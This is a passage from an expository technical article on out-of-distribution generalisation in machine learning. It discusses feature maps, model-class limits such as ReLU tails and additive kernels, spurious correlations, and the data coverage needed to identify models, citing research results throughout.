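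With ω = 0.90, the features repeat every 400° instead of every 360°. The training angles then cover most of the circle without overlapping, so no two training inputs share the same features and the network can fit them all. But the features place test inputs incorrectly. An angle of 460° should give the same answer as 100°, but its features match those of 60°, so the prediction lags 40° behind the truth. The same lag affects most test angles, except those between 360° and 400°, which fall in the part of the circle that the training data left empty. A lag of this kind would by itself cause an error of about 0.27 for ω = 0.90, 0.13 for 0.95 and 0.05 for 0.98, all close to the measured values.

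With ω = 1.10, the features repeat about every 327°, which is shorter than the window. Angles of 10° and 337° therefore have the same coordinates, although their sines are 0.17 and −0.39, and no network can fit both. Merging training inputs that have different answers raises the training error, whereas misplacing test inputs does not.

Letting the network learn the frequencies did not solve the problem. Aguilar and colleagues started the frequencies at random values between 0.1 and 10. For two angles, the error outside the window averaged 0.509, compared with 0.560 for raw angles and 0.003 for the exact map in the same set of 100 runs. A network can fit the window almost perfectly with a frequency that is too low, so training provided little signal for finding the exact one.

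Adding random noise to the correct features is a milder fault. It raises the errors inside and outside the window together, for example to 0.088 and 0.087 at a noise level of 0.2, so an ordinary test on held-out data would reveal the problem.

Correcting only some of the inputs can be worse than correcting none. Aguilar and colleagues applied the exact map to some of four input angles and left the others raw.

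| Angles with the exact map | Error outside the window |
|---|---|
| None | 0.353 |
| One | 0.503 |
| Two | 0.599 |
| Three | 0.535 |
| All four | 0.009 |

The error inside the window stayed below 0.02 in every case. The paper attributes the pattern to the product term, which couples all four angles, so that one misplaced angle spoils the contribution of the rest. This coupling may be part of the cause, but the product term accounts for only about an eighth of the target's variance, and the paper reports no comparison with a purely additive target. Whatever the cause, partially correcting the features can raise the OOD error.

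### Features that look the same in every domain

If one training window isn't enough to identify the right features, data from several domains might be. A domain is a source of data with its own distribution, such as a hospital or a city. A popular approach is to look for invariant features, whose distribution is the same in every domain, in the hope that a rule based on them will also work in new domains. Invariance is one of many possible assumptions. Arjovsky (2019), in *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, starts from the premise that out-of-distribution generalisation is impossible without some assumption about the task.

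In domain adaptation, one version of the problem, the learner has labelled examples from a source domain and unlabelled inputs from the target domain. A common method trains one network to produce features that predict the source labels, and a second network to identify an input's domain from those features. The first network also learns to produce features that the second network cannot use to do this.

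Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, showed that this can produce perfectly matched features and a useless classifier. In their example the inputs are single numbers:

- In the source domain, x lies between −1 and 0, and the label is 1 if x is above −½.
- In the target domain, x lies between 1 and 2, and the label is 1 if x is below 1½.

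On the raw inputs, a simple rule that outputs 1 when x lies between −½ and 1½, and 0 otherwise, is correct in both domains. A representation that adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input spreads both domains evenly over the interval from 0 to 1, so its features are perfectly invariant. But the source input −0.25, with label 1, and the target input 1.75, with label 0, both become 0.75. The source and target labels are opposite in this way across the whole interval, so a classifier's error rates on the two domains always add up to 1, and lowering one raises the other.

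Like the Fourier map, the map in this example folds its input. The Fourier map merges numbers 2π apart, where the sine has equal values, but this map merges numbers 2 apart, where the labels are opposite. Comparing feature distributions across domains can't distinguish a good fold from a bad one, because the comparison doesn't use the target's labels.

Invariance also causes errors when the domains differ in how common each label is. Suppose half the source patients have a disease but only a tenth of the target patients do. If the features are perfectly invariant, any classifier that uses them predicts disease equally often in both domains. A classifier that makes no mistakes on the source therefore predicts disease for half of the target patients, so it misdiagnoses at least 40 per cent of target patients. Zhao and colleagues prove a general lower bound of this kind on the sum of the source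 and target errors, and the follow-up *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) calls the approach "fundamentally flawed" for domains with different label distributions.

Zhao and colleagues looked for the effect in three data sets of handwritten and street-number digits whose label frequencies differ. In four transfers between them, accuracy on the target rose within the first ten iterations and then slowly declined, while accuracy on the source kept improving. Their theory predicts this decline, but the experiment doesn't rule out other causes.

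The learner may also have to choose between two features that are each invariant and predictive. In an example from Johansson and colleagues, inputs (x₁, x₂) lie in a square centred on zero, and the label is 1 if x₂ is positive. The two coordinates always have opposite signs in the source domain and the same sign in the target domain. Each coordinate by itself is spread evenly over the same range in both domains. The rules "x₂ is positive" and "x₁ is negative" both classify the source perfectly, but the x₁ rule is wrong on every target input. The learner has no reason to choose x₂ based on the source labels and the unlabelled target inputs.

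With several labelled training domains, the learner can at least discard features whose link to the label changes from one training domain to the next. Ye, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Theoretical Framework of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, made precise what this needs in order to work. They define two quantities for each feature:

- Variation is the largest difference between the feature's distributions in any two domains, comparing examples with the same label.
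- Informativeness is how well the feature separates the labels. For each pair of labels, it takes the domain where they are least separated, then averages over the pairs.

"Towards a Theoretical Framework of Out-of-Distribution Generalization" calls a problem learnable if every sufficiently informative feature that varies little across the training domains also varies little across all domains. An expansion function bounds a feature's variation across all domains in terms of its variation across the training domains. The paper proves that, for learnable problems and models with a linear head, the worst error over all domains exceeds the worst error over the training domains by at most a constant times the expansion function's value at the model's training variation.

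Some problems are not learnable in this sense. In one example, every image of the digit 0 has a red background and every image of 1 has a blue background in all the training domains, but the colours are swapped in every other domain. Each digit's background colour stays the same across the training domains and predicts the label perfectly there, but it gives the wrong answer in every new domain.

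Ye and colleagues also measured about two million features from thousands of networks trained on Office-Home, a collection of object images in different visual styles. Some features varied little between the training domains but strongly once the test domain was included. These features were uninformative, and an expansion function did exist for features with an informativeness above 0.15. But plotting that function requires labelled data from the test domain, so learnability remains an assumption for any domain that nobody has sampled.

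Their theory suggests choosing between trained models by their accuracy on held-back data from the training domains, minus a penalty for variation across domains. On three image collections, this raised average accuracy in the unseen domain by 1.66, 1.00 and 0.63 percentage points compared with choosing by held-back accuracy alone. Stability across domains is therefore a useful clue, but the gains are small.

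Matching the distributions is also a stricter requirement than a representation needs to meet. Johansson and colleagues compare two problems. In the first, the training data cover every test input but with very different frequencies. In the second, part of the test distribution has no training data. By a standard measure of distance between distributions, the second problem is easier. But for placing test inputs, coverage matters far more than equal frequencies.

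### In what sense correct features are necessary

A representation must keep the distinctions that matter, because no head can recover a distinction that the representation has lost. Raw inputs keep every distinction, so this requirement can't be why a network needs Fourier features to extrapolate a sine.

Whether a model needs features that place the test inputs well depends on the model class. Aguilar and colleagues list an aligned representation among their three necessary conditions, but they also describe the feature map, the output scale and the model class as alternative ways to supply the same knowledge. A Fourier-series regression, for instance, gets the period from its class. TimesFM needed Fourier inputs much less than TabPFN did because TimesFM's pretraining already favoured waves. Users can't change the class of a frozen model such as TabPFN, so they have to supply new knowledge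 about the process through the inputs and outputs.

Wide training coverage can also take the place of good features. Johansson and colleagues consider input shift in which the training density is at least some fixed positive number ε wherever test inputs can occur. The learner can then weight each training example by how much more common its input is in the test distribution than in training, and the weighted average loss converges to the OOD error as the data grow. This works for any representation that keeps the relevant distinctions, including the raw inputs. If ε is small, a few examples receive very large weights and the estimate becomes unreliable, so good features can still greatly reduce the amount of data needed. The random colour changes in the hospital experiment are a practical version of this approach, since they widened the training data without changing the network's input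 format.

More than one map can be correct. The hospital task had at least two correct maps, and only one of them used the physics of dyes. With a linear head and no noise, any invertible linear mixture of the correct features works as well as the originals, because the head's weights can undo the mixing.

The claim that correct features are necessary therefore holds when the test inputs lie outside the support of the raw training data and neither the model class nor the learner's inductive bias already contains the structure needed to extrapolate the target. An ordinary network given raw x meets these conditions when it has to extrapolate the sine. It needs some other source of knowledge about the period, and a feature map is often the easiest way to provide it.

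## What the model class must contain and what it must rule out

In the multiplication task, the additive class failed because it did not contain the target, and the class with an extra a² term failed because it contained other functions that fitted the data equally well. A wider class is more likely to contain the target, but it also contains more of these other functions.

### A missing harmonic

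Aguilar and colleagues give an example of a model class that is too narrow. The target is sin(x)cos(2x), with training inputs from −π to π and test inputs from 2π to 4π. The features are sin x, cos x, sin 2x and cos 2x, which include both factors of the target. All four repeat every 2π, so each test input has the same features as some training input. Yet a linear head fitted by least squares had an OOD error of about 82 per cent, compared with 2.5 per cent for a neural network on the same features.

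A standard identity explains the gap:

sin(x)cos(2x) = ½ sin 3x − ½ sin x

A linear head can produce the target's −½ sin x term, but no weighted sum of the four features produces its ½ sin 3x term. Waves of different frequencies are uncorrelated over a full period, so least squares gives sin x a weight of −½ and misses the ½ sin 3x term. The missing term has a mean absolute value of 0.318, which is 82 per cent of the whole target's 0.388.

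The network can represent sin 3x because it can multiply features together, and sin 3x = 3 sin x − 4 sin³x. A linear head would do just as well with one extra feature, sin x cos 2x. Because everything in this task is periodic, the linear head's error is as large inside the training window as outside it, so an ordinary test would reveal the fault.

### The straight tails of ReLU networks

However flexible a ReLU network is inside the training range, its output along any fixed direction becomes a straight line far enough outside it. A ReLU unit computes max(0, w·x + b). Along a direction v from the origin, x = tv, so w·x + b = t(w·v) + b, which changes sign at most once as t grows. After that, the unit's output is either zero or a straight line in t. A network with one hidden layer adds up such units, so its output is also a straight line after the last sign change. Deeper ReLU networks also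 end in straight lines because they have only finitely many linear pieces.

This argument does not establish how far out the last corner lies. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) studies two-layer networks in the "neural tangent kernel" regime, an idealisation with infinite width and infinitesimal training steps, in which a network behaves like a linear model on fixed features. It proves that the slope of such a network along any direction approaches its final value at a rate of 1/t, where t is the distance along that direction. In ordinary trained networks, the predictions straightened almost immediately outside the training range, where straight lines fitted to them had an R² above 0.99 (1 is a perfect fit).

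A ReLU network can extrapolate only targets that are nearly linear along each ray from the origin. Xu and colleagues found that networks trained on quadratics, cosines and square roots failed to extrapolate beyond their training data. With suitable settings, networks did extrapolate the sum of the absolute values of the inputs, which has corners but is linear along every ray.

A network can fail to extrapolate even a linear target if its training data miss some directions. For example, a network with a single input and two units, a·max(0, x) + b·max(0, −x), needs a = 1 and b = −1 to reproduce y = x. If every training input is positive, the second unit always outputs zero and b stays at its starting value. A single positive example would be enough to determine the linear model y = wx. For d inputs, Xu and colleagues proved that a network in the idealised regime recovers a linear target everywhere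 if it trains on d perpendicular directions and their opposites. With randomly drawn data, a large sample is enough if the support contains a connected region that meets every direction from the origin, such as a cube around it. In their experiments, errors were much larger when some inputs had only one sign or when one input never varied.

These results are about ReLU. Rocha and colleagues tested other activations by training networks with one hidden layer of 64 units on x², using inputs from −3 to 3.

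| Activation | Behaviour outside the training range |
|---|---|
| ReLU | Extends the slope at the edge, roughly as 6x − 9, which gives 27 at x = 6 instead of 36 |
| Sigmoid | Levels off, near 20 on one side and 23 on the other |
| GELU | Tends to straight lines with slopes of −5.93 and 5.50, and gives about 1,100 at x = 200 instead of 40,000 |

The GELU result is the least obvious. The network diverged on both sides, even though a single GELU unit, common in Transformers, goes flat on one side and straight on the other. Fitting a symmetric curve generally takes units that face both ways. This network had 34 units with positive input weights and 30 with negative ones, and each group produced one tail. Of 15 networks with various widths and starting weights, 14 diverged on both sides. In the exception, all the input weights ended up positive and the left tail went flat. Between −6 and 6, the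 GELU network followed the parabola better than the other two, so a test just outside the training range would have made it look like the best choice.

Unbounded tails also require an unbounded output. Rocha and colleagues cite Kang and others, who found on eight data sets with high-dimensional inputs that predictions drifted towards a constant as the inputs became less familiar. This constant was close to the best guess one could make without seeing the input. Probabilities can't diverge, and normalisation layers keep a network's internal values within bounds. In such cases the prediction is still wrong, but it looks more plausible.

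One way to get better tails is to choose an activation that resembles the target. Xu and colleagues found that tanh networks could extrapolate a tanh function if the training range was wide enough, and that two-layer networks of squaring units could extrapolate quadratics. Four-layer networks of squaring units could not, because the extra layers produce polynomials of higher degree. Yet the deeper network need not have lost the quadratic. Since

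x = ¼(x + 1)² − ¼(x − 1)²

a layer of squaring units with bias terms can pass its input on unchanged. Depth added rivals to the class without removing the target.

Another way is to build the nonlinear step into the architecture. The shortest distance to a point in a road network can be found by adding the shortest distance to each neighbouring point to the length of the road from there, then taking the smallest sum. If the architecture takes the minimum, the trained part only has to learn the addition, which is linear. Xu and colleagues used this idea in graph neural networks, which pass information along the links of a graph. When the inputs and training data were also suitable, the networks predicted shortest paths on graphs with sizes, structures and link lengths not seen in training.

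### Adding up values for familiar combinations

Many target functions take combinations of categories as inputs, such as a shape and a colour, so they have no straight line to extend. The test inputs are new combinations of known parts. Lippl and Stachenfeld (2025), in *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, worked out what a large family of models can do with these new combinations.

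Their theory covers kernel models, which keep a feature map fixed and train only a linear head. Such a model's prediction is a weighted sum of the similarities between the new input and each training input:

f(x) = Σ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ)

The similarity K is the inner product of the two inputs' feature vectors, and training sets the weights aᵢ. Lippl and Stachenfeld call a representation compositionally structured if K depends only on how many components two inputs share. A red circle is then exactly as similar to a blue circle as to a red square. Features that list each component separately have this property, and they are close to ideal because every component is cleanly available. Passing them through an infinitely wide network with random weights preserves the property.

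With two components, a few lines are enough to show the limitation. Let k₀ and k₁ be the similarities of inputs that share no component and one component. If the test pair (z₁, z₂) is new, no training input shares both of its components. Every training input then contributes aᵢk₀, plus an extra aᵢ(k₁ − k₀) if it shares z₁ or z₂:

f(z₁, z₂) = k₀ Σ aᵢ + (k₁ − k₀) Σ(same z₁) aᵢ + (k₁ − k₀) Σ(same z₂) aᵢ

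The first sum is a constant, the next depends only on z₁, and the last depends only on z₂. The model's output for a new pair is therefore one value for the shape plus one for the colour. For a training pair, the output also includes a term from the pair's similarity with itself, which lets the model fit any training outputs. With three or more components, the model can also add a value for each partial combination that occurred in training.

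Some simple reasoning tasks are beyond such a sum. Suppose that items belong to hidden groups, and the task is to tell whether two items are in the same group. From A = B and B = C, the learner should infer A = C. Let A and C belong to one group and D and F to another, and let a positive score mean "same". Any sum of separate values satisfies

f(A, C) + f(D, F) = f(A, F) + f(D, C)

because the same four values appear on both sides. The correct answers make the left side positive and the right side negative. If all four pairs are missing from the training data, the model must get at least one of them wrong, however many other pairs it trains on. Ordering is different. To infer A > C from A > B and B > C, a model can give each item a value according to its rank and subtract one from the other.

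A target's interaction order is the largest number of features whose joint effect cannot be split into separate effects. Ordering by rank has order one, and belonging to the same group has order two. These kernel models are limited to order one on new pairs. Abbe and colleagues' networks failed similarly, replacing a product with a sum at the combination missing from their training set.

The theorem doesn't cover networks that change their features during training. Lippl and Stachenfeld trained convolutional networks, residual networks and vision Transformers on images made by joining several smaller pictures, and found that a sum of values for familiar combinations predicted the networks' responses well. But such a sum can solve the tasks they used, so the experiments don't show that deep networks are also limited to such sums on tasks that require something else.

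### When every relevant variable is known

In *Factorization Regret Mediates Compositional Generalization in Latent Space*, Schwarcz (2026) asks what can still go wrong once a learner knows which variables matter. In his simulated tasks, a few hidden variables jointly determine how likely each observation is, and an agent must infer the value of one of them from a series of observations.

In a small example of this difficulty, two hidden switches are each up or down with equal probability. A lamp lights if their positions match, and a buzzer sounds if the second switch is up. If the lamp is lit and the buzzer sounds, the first switch must be up. An observer who keeps a separate belief about each switch can't reach this conclusion. Averaged over the second switch, the lamp is equally likely to light whether the first is up or down, so it seems to carry no information about the first switch.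 The buzzer depends only on the second switch, so the belief about the first stays at one half.

Factorization regret measures this loss. It compares the belief of an observer who tracks all the variables jointly with that of a "naive" observer who tracks them separately, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The regret is one bit in the example with the switches, and zero if the variables don't interact.

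Schwarcz then compared two kinds of recurrent network, which process observations one at a time. Training adjusts only the readout of an echo state network, whose internal connections are random and fixed, but it adjusts everything in a fully trained network. Both networks received the observations and the parameters describing how the variables interact, and both were trained to match the joint observer's belief. With two interacting variables, the fully trained network reached the optimum, while the echo state network levelled off at the naive observer's accuracy. This difference persisted when both networks had the same number of trainable parameters, so a shortage of them does not explain it. With one variable, the difference disappeared. In a sizeable share of episodes, the naive observer and the echo state network became less likely to choose the correct answer as evidence accumulated.

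An echo state network is closely parallel to a kernel model, since it is also a linear readout on fixed features. But its match with the naive observer was measured rather than proved, and only for ordinary accuracy, not for accuracy on unfamiliar combinations. In a further experiment on such combinations, Schwarcz reserved a tenth of the variables, allowed at most one of them in each training episode, and tested on episodes made up entirely of reserved variables. A network that learned a reusable description of how each variable interacts with others could handle these episodes, but only when the world contained enough variables to learn from.

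### Correct features, wrong continuation

The examples so far favour large, flexible model classes, but Aguilar and colleagues also report three tasks in which flexibility does harm. In each, they compare least squares with a network with five hidden layers, using features that turn the target into a straight line or a plane.

| Task | Least squares, inside | Network, inside | Least squares, outside | Network, outside | Network on raw inputs, outside |
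|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 1.0% | 1.4% | 3.2% | 83.3% | 85.1% |
| Kepler's third law | 4.2% | 4.4% | 3.8% | 60.9% | 79.0% |
| Reaction kinetics | 0.0% | 1.4% | 0.0% | 16.9% | 24.4% |

The power law is the earlier logarithm example, with training from 1 to 2 and testing from 2 to 10, here for y = x² with some noise. The Kepler task uses real planets around other stars. The law states that

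log T = constant + 1.5 log a − 0.5 log M

where T is the orbital period, a the size of the orbit and M the mass of the star. Aguilar and colleagues trained on 1,881 planets with orbits less than half the size of the Earth's and tested on 481 planets with larger ones. Least squares recovered exponents of 1.493 and −0.493. In the kinetics task, two simulated substances react, and the rate of change of the first is F − Bx₁ − Rx₁x₂. With the features 1, x₁ and x₁x₂, least squares only has to find three constants.

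The network's class is wide enough to approximate all three targets. Its tanh units are almost linear near zero, so a network with small input weights and large output weights can approximate a line as closely as desired over any bounded range. But the class also contains functions that follow the line up to the edge of the training data and then bend, and these fit that data just as well.

Training did not produce the line either, and in the power law task the network's curve nearly levelled off. A model that predicted 4, the true value at the edge of the training range, for every test input would have an error of about 90 per cent, compared with 83 per cent for the network. Using correct features instead of raw inputs reduced the network's error by less than two percentage points.

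Part of this error must come from using tanh units, which saturate. A ReLU network extrapolates in straight lines, which is the right shape for these targets, and might do considerably better if the training data determined the slope. The table is therefore good evidence that correct features don't make up for a poorly matched model class, but it doesn't show that every network would fail by this much.

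Extra parameters do little harm when there are enough data to determine them. When Aguilar and colleagues added the star's radius and temperature, which do not appear in Kepler's law, to the least-squares model of planetary orbits, the error rose only from 3.8 to 4.4 per cent. Data from nearly two thousand planets are enough to show that the additional weights should be close to zero.

The wide class easily performed best on sin(x)cos(2x) because the Fourier features map the test inputs to feature values already covered in training. With such features, almost any class that contains the target will work. Features that make the target linear, such as logarithms, require a class restricted to straight lines or a training method that strongly favours them.

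### How training divides the credit

When several solutions fit the training data equally well, chance can affect which one the model learns. Aguilar and colleagues trained a Transformer on a task in which the correct labels in a sequence repeated every 64 steps, and the model had to continue the pattern beyond the training length. The model had four position frequencies that it could adjust during training, and it was able to reach the right one. It made no errors within the training range, but outside it the error averaged 66.7 per cent over three runs, with a standard deviation of 47.1, which is about what one near-perfect run and two near-total failures would produce. The runs used the same task and architecture but different random seeds.

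Linear models are more predictable. If gradient descent starts from zero and minimises squared error, it returns the minimum-norm solution, which is the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared weights. Lippl and Stachenfeld showed that this solution can fail at a task that the model class can solve perfectly.

The task is to add two hidden numbers, each from −4 to 4, where the training set contains only the pairs in which at least one number is 0. The target is a plain sum, so a kernel model can represent it. But the model can fit the training example (3, 0) by assigning the value 3 either to the first component or to the specific pair (3, 0), and only the first helps with new pairs. The minimum-norm solution splits the value between them in proportion to how strongly the features encode each. If the features devote a share of 0.4 to each single component and 0.2 to the pair, the component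 gets two thirds of the value. The model then fits every training example exactly but predicts 4.67 for 3 + 4 instead of 7.

Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a memorisation leak and give its size. Predictions on new pairs shrink by the factor

m = pS / (1 + (p − 2)S)

where S is the share for a single component and p is the number of values that occur in training with every possible partner. In the example S = 0.4 and p = 1, so m = ⅔. With p = 4 it would be 0.89. Only features with no separate encoding of pairs, for which S = ½, give m = 1. Very deep ReLU networks with random weights go to the other extreme and encode almost nothing except the complete combination, which makes them look-up tables.

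The trained image networks behaved much as the formula predicts. Their answers to new sums were too small by a roughly constant factor, and that factor was closer to 1 with larger training sets. For the convolutional networks, the factor also rose when the two digits were further apart, which made the internal representation less specific to pairs.

A second task produced a more dramatic failure. A context signal determines which of two features decides the category, and each feature points to category 1 or category 2. In the hardest version, the training data leave out every case where the first feature points to 2 and the second to 1. Three kinds of case remain:

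| First feature | Second feature | Answer if the first decides | Answer if the second decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A model can get two thirds of the training cases right by looking only at the context, answering 1 when the first feature decides and 2 when the second does, and it can memorise the exceptions. This shortcut is always wrong on the cases left out of training, where the correct answer is 2 when the first feature decides and 1 when the second does. Kernel models scored either 0 or 100 per cent on these cases, depending on their depth and activation. The trained image networks scored below chance in this version of the task, and above chance in two easier versions that left out fewer combinations.

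### Backgrounds that training uses even when shapes suffice

Image classifiers show the same weakness on a larger scale. If most cows in the training photographs stand on grass and most camels on sand, a classifier may rely on the background and fail on a cow in the desert. One explanation is that the animal's shape is hard to make out, so the background adds information. In *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) asked why classifiers fail this way even when the shape is sufficient. They studied tasks in which a simple feature determines the label in every domain, while the background takes only two values and predicts the label correctly only some of the time. They traced the failure of linear classifiers to two sources.

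One is an imbalance in numbers. Suppose that shape and background are each scored as +1 for "camel" and −1 for "cow", that the shape is always right and that the background is right in 90 per cent of the training images. Let w and u be the weights on shape and background. With the exponential loss, one of the losses that Nagarajan and colleagues analyse, the average loss is

0.9 e^−(w + u) + 0.1 e^−(w − u)

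Gradient descent raises u until the gradients from the two groups cancel, which happens at u = ½ ln 9, or about 1.10. The shape weight w keeps growing, but only as the logarithm of the training time. The background's relative influence u/w therefore tends to zero, as the theory of fully trained classifiers predicts, but slowly. If a gradient step of size 1 counts as one unit of time, u/w falls to 0.1 after about 100,000 units and to 0.05 after about 6 billion. If training stops earlier, the classifier still uses the background, and a background more extreme than those in training can outweigh the shape.

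The other source is geometric, and more training does not remove it. Gradient descent on a classification loss eventually approaches the max-margin classifier, which has the smallest weights that put every training example on the correct side of the boundary by at least a fixed margin. Separating thousands of varied animals by shape alone may take large weights. If the classifier also puts some weight on the background, shape has to contribute less for the many typical images and more only for the few exceptions. Small weights are enough to fit a few exceptions, so the total weight can be smaller than with shape alone.

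Nagarajan and colleagues saw the effect in a linear classifier trained to separate the digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9, with an added "background colour" feature. As the colour's agreement with the label in training rose from 50 to 100 per cent, accuracy on test images with the opposite colours fell steadily. They also proved that, in easy tasks like this one, linear classifiers do not rely on the background if the training data has neither statistical nor geometric skew.

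A third influence is the scale of the features. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, rewrote the max-margin problem so that each direction in feature space has unit variance. The quantity to minimise becomes

Σ vₖ² / λₖ

where vₖ is the weight on direction k and λₖ is that direction's original variance. Using a direction that varies five times as widely costs a twenty-fifth as much. If the background produces larger variations in the features than the shape does, training favours it for that reason alone.

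Whitening removes this advantage by rescaling and rotating the features so that every direction has the same variance and no two are correlated. Holstege and colleagues tested it on simulated data with one reliable feature, one misleading feature and many noise features. The misleading feature was on five times the scale of the reliable one, and it agreed with the label in 90 per cent of training examples but only half of test examples. Without whitening, the classifier relied on the misleading feature for most of the data and used the noise features to fit the exceptions. After whitening, accuracy was almost perfect as long as there were fewer noise features than the 1,000 training examples. For cases with more noise features than examples, they derived the limiting weights of the max-margin classifier. With their settings, these are 0.97 on the reliable feature and, after correcting for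 scale, 0.02 on the misleading one.

This qualifies the earlier claim that an invertible linear mixture of the correct features is as good as the originals, which holds when the data determine the head's weights. If several heads fit the data, the minimum-norm rule selects different ones for different mixtures, so rescaling the features can change the predictions even though it adds no information. Whitening is no more neutral than the original scale. It helps when the misleading features have high variance, but when the reliable features do, it removes a difference in scale that would have favoured them.

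### Retraining the last layer

If a classifier relies on backgrounds, either its features don't capture the shape or its last layer doesn't use that information. Kirichenko and colleagues tested which was true in 2022. They froze all of a trained network except the last layer, then trained a new last layer on held-out data with equal numbers of examples from every group. A group is a combination such as "water bird on land". Accuracy on the worst group rose substantially, so the features must already have captured the shape.

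Other researchers then found that retraining also helped, though less, when the held-out data were an ordinary subset of the training data, with the same imbalance between groups. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) tried to explain this unexpected gain. They first suspected that training pulls the representations of all examples in a class towards a single point, dominated by the largest group. Held-out examples would not be pulled in this way, so a new head trained on them would approach a max-margin classifier that ignores the background.

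Their measurements on two image and two text data sets did not support the idea. The squeezing either did not occur or began only after the usual length of training, and the new head approached the max-margin solution extremely slowly. The benefit of retraining depended on the balance between groups. Retraining did not improve on the original network when the held-out data really had the same group proportions as the training data, but it brought large improvements when the groups in the held-out data were better balanced. Two popular methods that need no group labels turned out to work because they balance the groups indirectly. One weights classes equally, and the other gives more weight to examples that the original network classifies badly, which often belong to small groups.

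The calculation with cows and camels suggests why balance is so effective. With equal groups, the factors 0.9 and 0.1 both become 0.5, and the background weight becomes ½ ln 1, which is zero. This requires no new feature or kind of head. The method does depend on the original network having learned the reliable feature, and Holstege and colleagues note that retraining the last layer is sometimes not enough.

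### Whether the optimiser is a fourth condition

If only one function in the class fits the noise-free data, any procedure that fits the data exactly will find that function. The optimiser matters when it fails to fit the data, or when several functions fit and it determines which one is learned.

The narrower class described earlier, which contains only the functions that training can return, covers both cases, so a guarantee needs no fourth condition.

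The drawback is that the architecture alone no longer determines the class. In the Transformer with adjustable frequencies, the class varied with the random seed. In the cow and camel example, the weights depended on training time and on the proportions of the groups, even though changing those proportions does not change the support of the data. Whitening changed the selected function without changing the information in the features or the set of possible linear heads.

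That last case is the best argument for treating selection separately in practice. A developer who checked the features, the architecture and the range of the data would find nothing to correct, but a single rescaling before training the head fixed the problem.

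## How much of the representation space the training data must cover

A model can have the right features and a function class that contains the target, and still have too little data to extrapolate. How much data it needs depends on the class. In the multiplication task, four examples were enough to determine the model with one product term, but not once the class also included an a² term. For simple classes, we can calculate exactly how much data is needed.

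### Counting directions

Determining the p weights of a linear head requires p training examples whose feature vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Without noise, those p examples determine the prediction at every input, however far it is from the training data. A million examples whose feature vectors all point in the same direction determine only one combination of the weights. The training data must therefore span the representation space, but its density and its distance from the test input matter only when there is noise.

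A broader class of models needs training examples in more directions, even when the target is the same. For a linear target with d inputs and no constant term, d linearly independent examples are enough to determine a linear model, but the guarantee that Xu and colleagues proved for ReLU networks also requires examples in the opposite directions.

### Completing a table of combinations

Many targets take combinations of attribute values as inputs. Suppose a shop sells chairs with n frames and n fabrics, and the price of a chair is one amount for the frame plus another for the fabric. A customer knows some of the n² prices and wants to work out the rest. Three prices can give a fourth:

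price(B, 2) = price(B, 1) + price(A, 2) − price(A, 1)

Here A and B are frames, and 1 and 2 are fabrics. Longer chains of known prices work the same way, with alternating signs.

We can draw the known prices as a graph, with a dot for each frame and each fabric, and a line between a frame and a fabric if the customer knows the price of that chair. The customer can work out an unknown price exactly when a path of lines connects its frame to its fabric. They can work out every price when the lines join all 2n dots into one network, which takes at least 2n − 1 lines. With ten frames and ten fabrics, 19 prices can determine all 100, and with a hundred of each, 199 can determine all 10,000.

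One arrangement that works is a cross, with one frame in every fabric and one fabric on every frame. A customer who notes prices at random, with repeats allowed, needs more prices, about 50 for a 90 per cent chance of seeing all ten frames and all ten fabrics.

Seeing every frame and every fabric is not enough, though. Suppose there are four of each, and the customer knows eight prices in two separate blocks:

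| | Fabric 1 | Fabric 2 | Fabric 3 | Fabric 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frame A | known | known | +t | +t |
| Frame B | known | known | +t | +t |
| Frame C | −t | −t | known | known |
| Frame D | −t | −t | known | known |

The eight known prices don't determine the other eight because no line connects the two blocks, even though every frame and every fabric appears twice and eight is more than the minimum of seven. If we add any amount t to the prices of frames A and B and subtract t from the prices of fabrics 1 and 2, the known prices stay the same and the unknown ones change as the table shows. Within each block, any three prices determine the fourth, so the eight prices give only six independent facts about seven unknowns. One more price from either empty block would determine the rest.

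Held-out data can't reveal this gap. If the customer hides one of the eight known prices, a model can predict it perfectly from the other three in its block. A model that passes this test every time can still be wrong by any amount on a chair that combines the blocks.

In Lippl and Stachenfeld's addition task, the training pairs formed a cross, one row and one column of the 9-by-9 table of possible pairs. These 17 of the 81 pairs are the minimum needed to determine an additive model. But the features of their kernel models also encoded specific pairs. When a model can adjust its output separately for every pair, all 81 pairs are needed to determine a single function.

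### More attributes and higher interaction orders

The same count extends to more attributes. Three attributes with four values each give 64 combinations. If we choose one value of each attribute as its base, an additive model has one unknown for the combination of base values and three for each attribute, one for each non-base value. A model with pairwise effects adds 3 × 3 = 9 unknowns for each of the three pairs of attributes, and a model with three-way effects adds another 3 × 3 × 3 = 27.

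| Largest interaction order in the class | Unknowns | Share of the 64 combinations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (separate effects) | 1 + 9 = 10 | 16% |
| 2 (pairwise effects) | 10 + 27 = 37 | 58% |
| 3 (any function) | 37 + 27 = 64 | 100% |

For k attributes with n values each, the number of unknowns is the sum of C(k, j)(n − 1)ʲ, where j runs from 0 to the largest interaction order and C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose j attributes from k. As attributes are added, the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of unknowns in a low-order model. Ten attributes with ten values each have ten billion combinations, but an additive model has only 91 unknowns and a pairwise model 3,736.

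Identifying the whole model takes at least as many distinct combinations as there are unknowns. As with the chairs, a training set can contain more combinations than that and still fail to identify the model if they are badly placed.

### New combinations of continuous inputs

Continuous inputs raise the same problem. A forecaster may have data from hot dry days and cool wet days, and then face a hot wet one. Each temperature and each humidity is familiar, and only the combination is new. Dong and Ma (2023), in *First Steps Toward Understanding the Extrapolation of Nonlinear Models to Unseen Domains*, study shifts of this kind, in which the distribution of each input stays roughly the same while the joint distribution may change much more. They prove that models of the form

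f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

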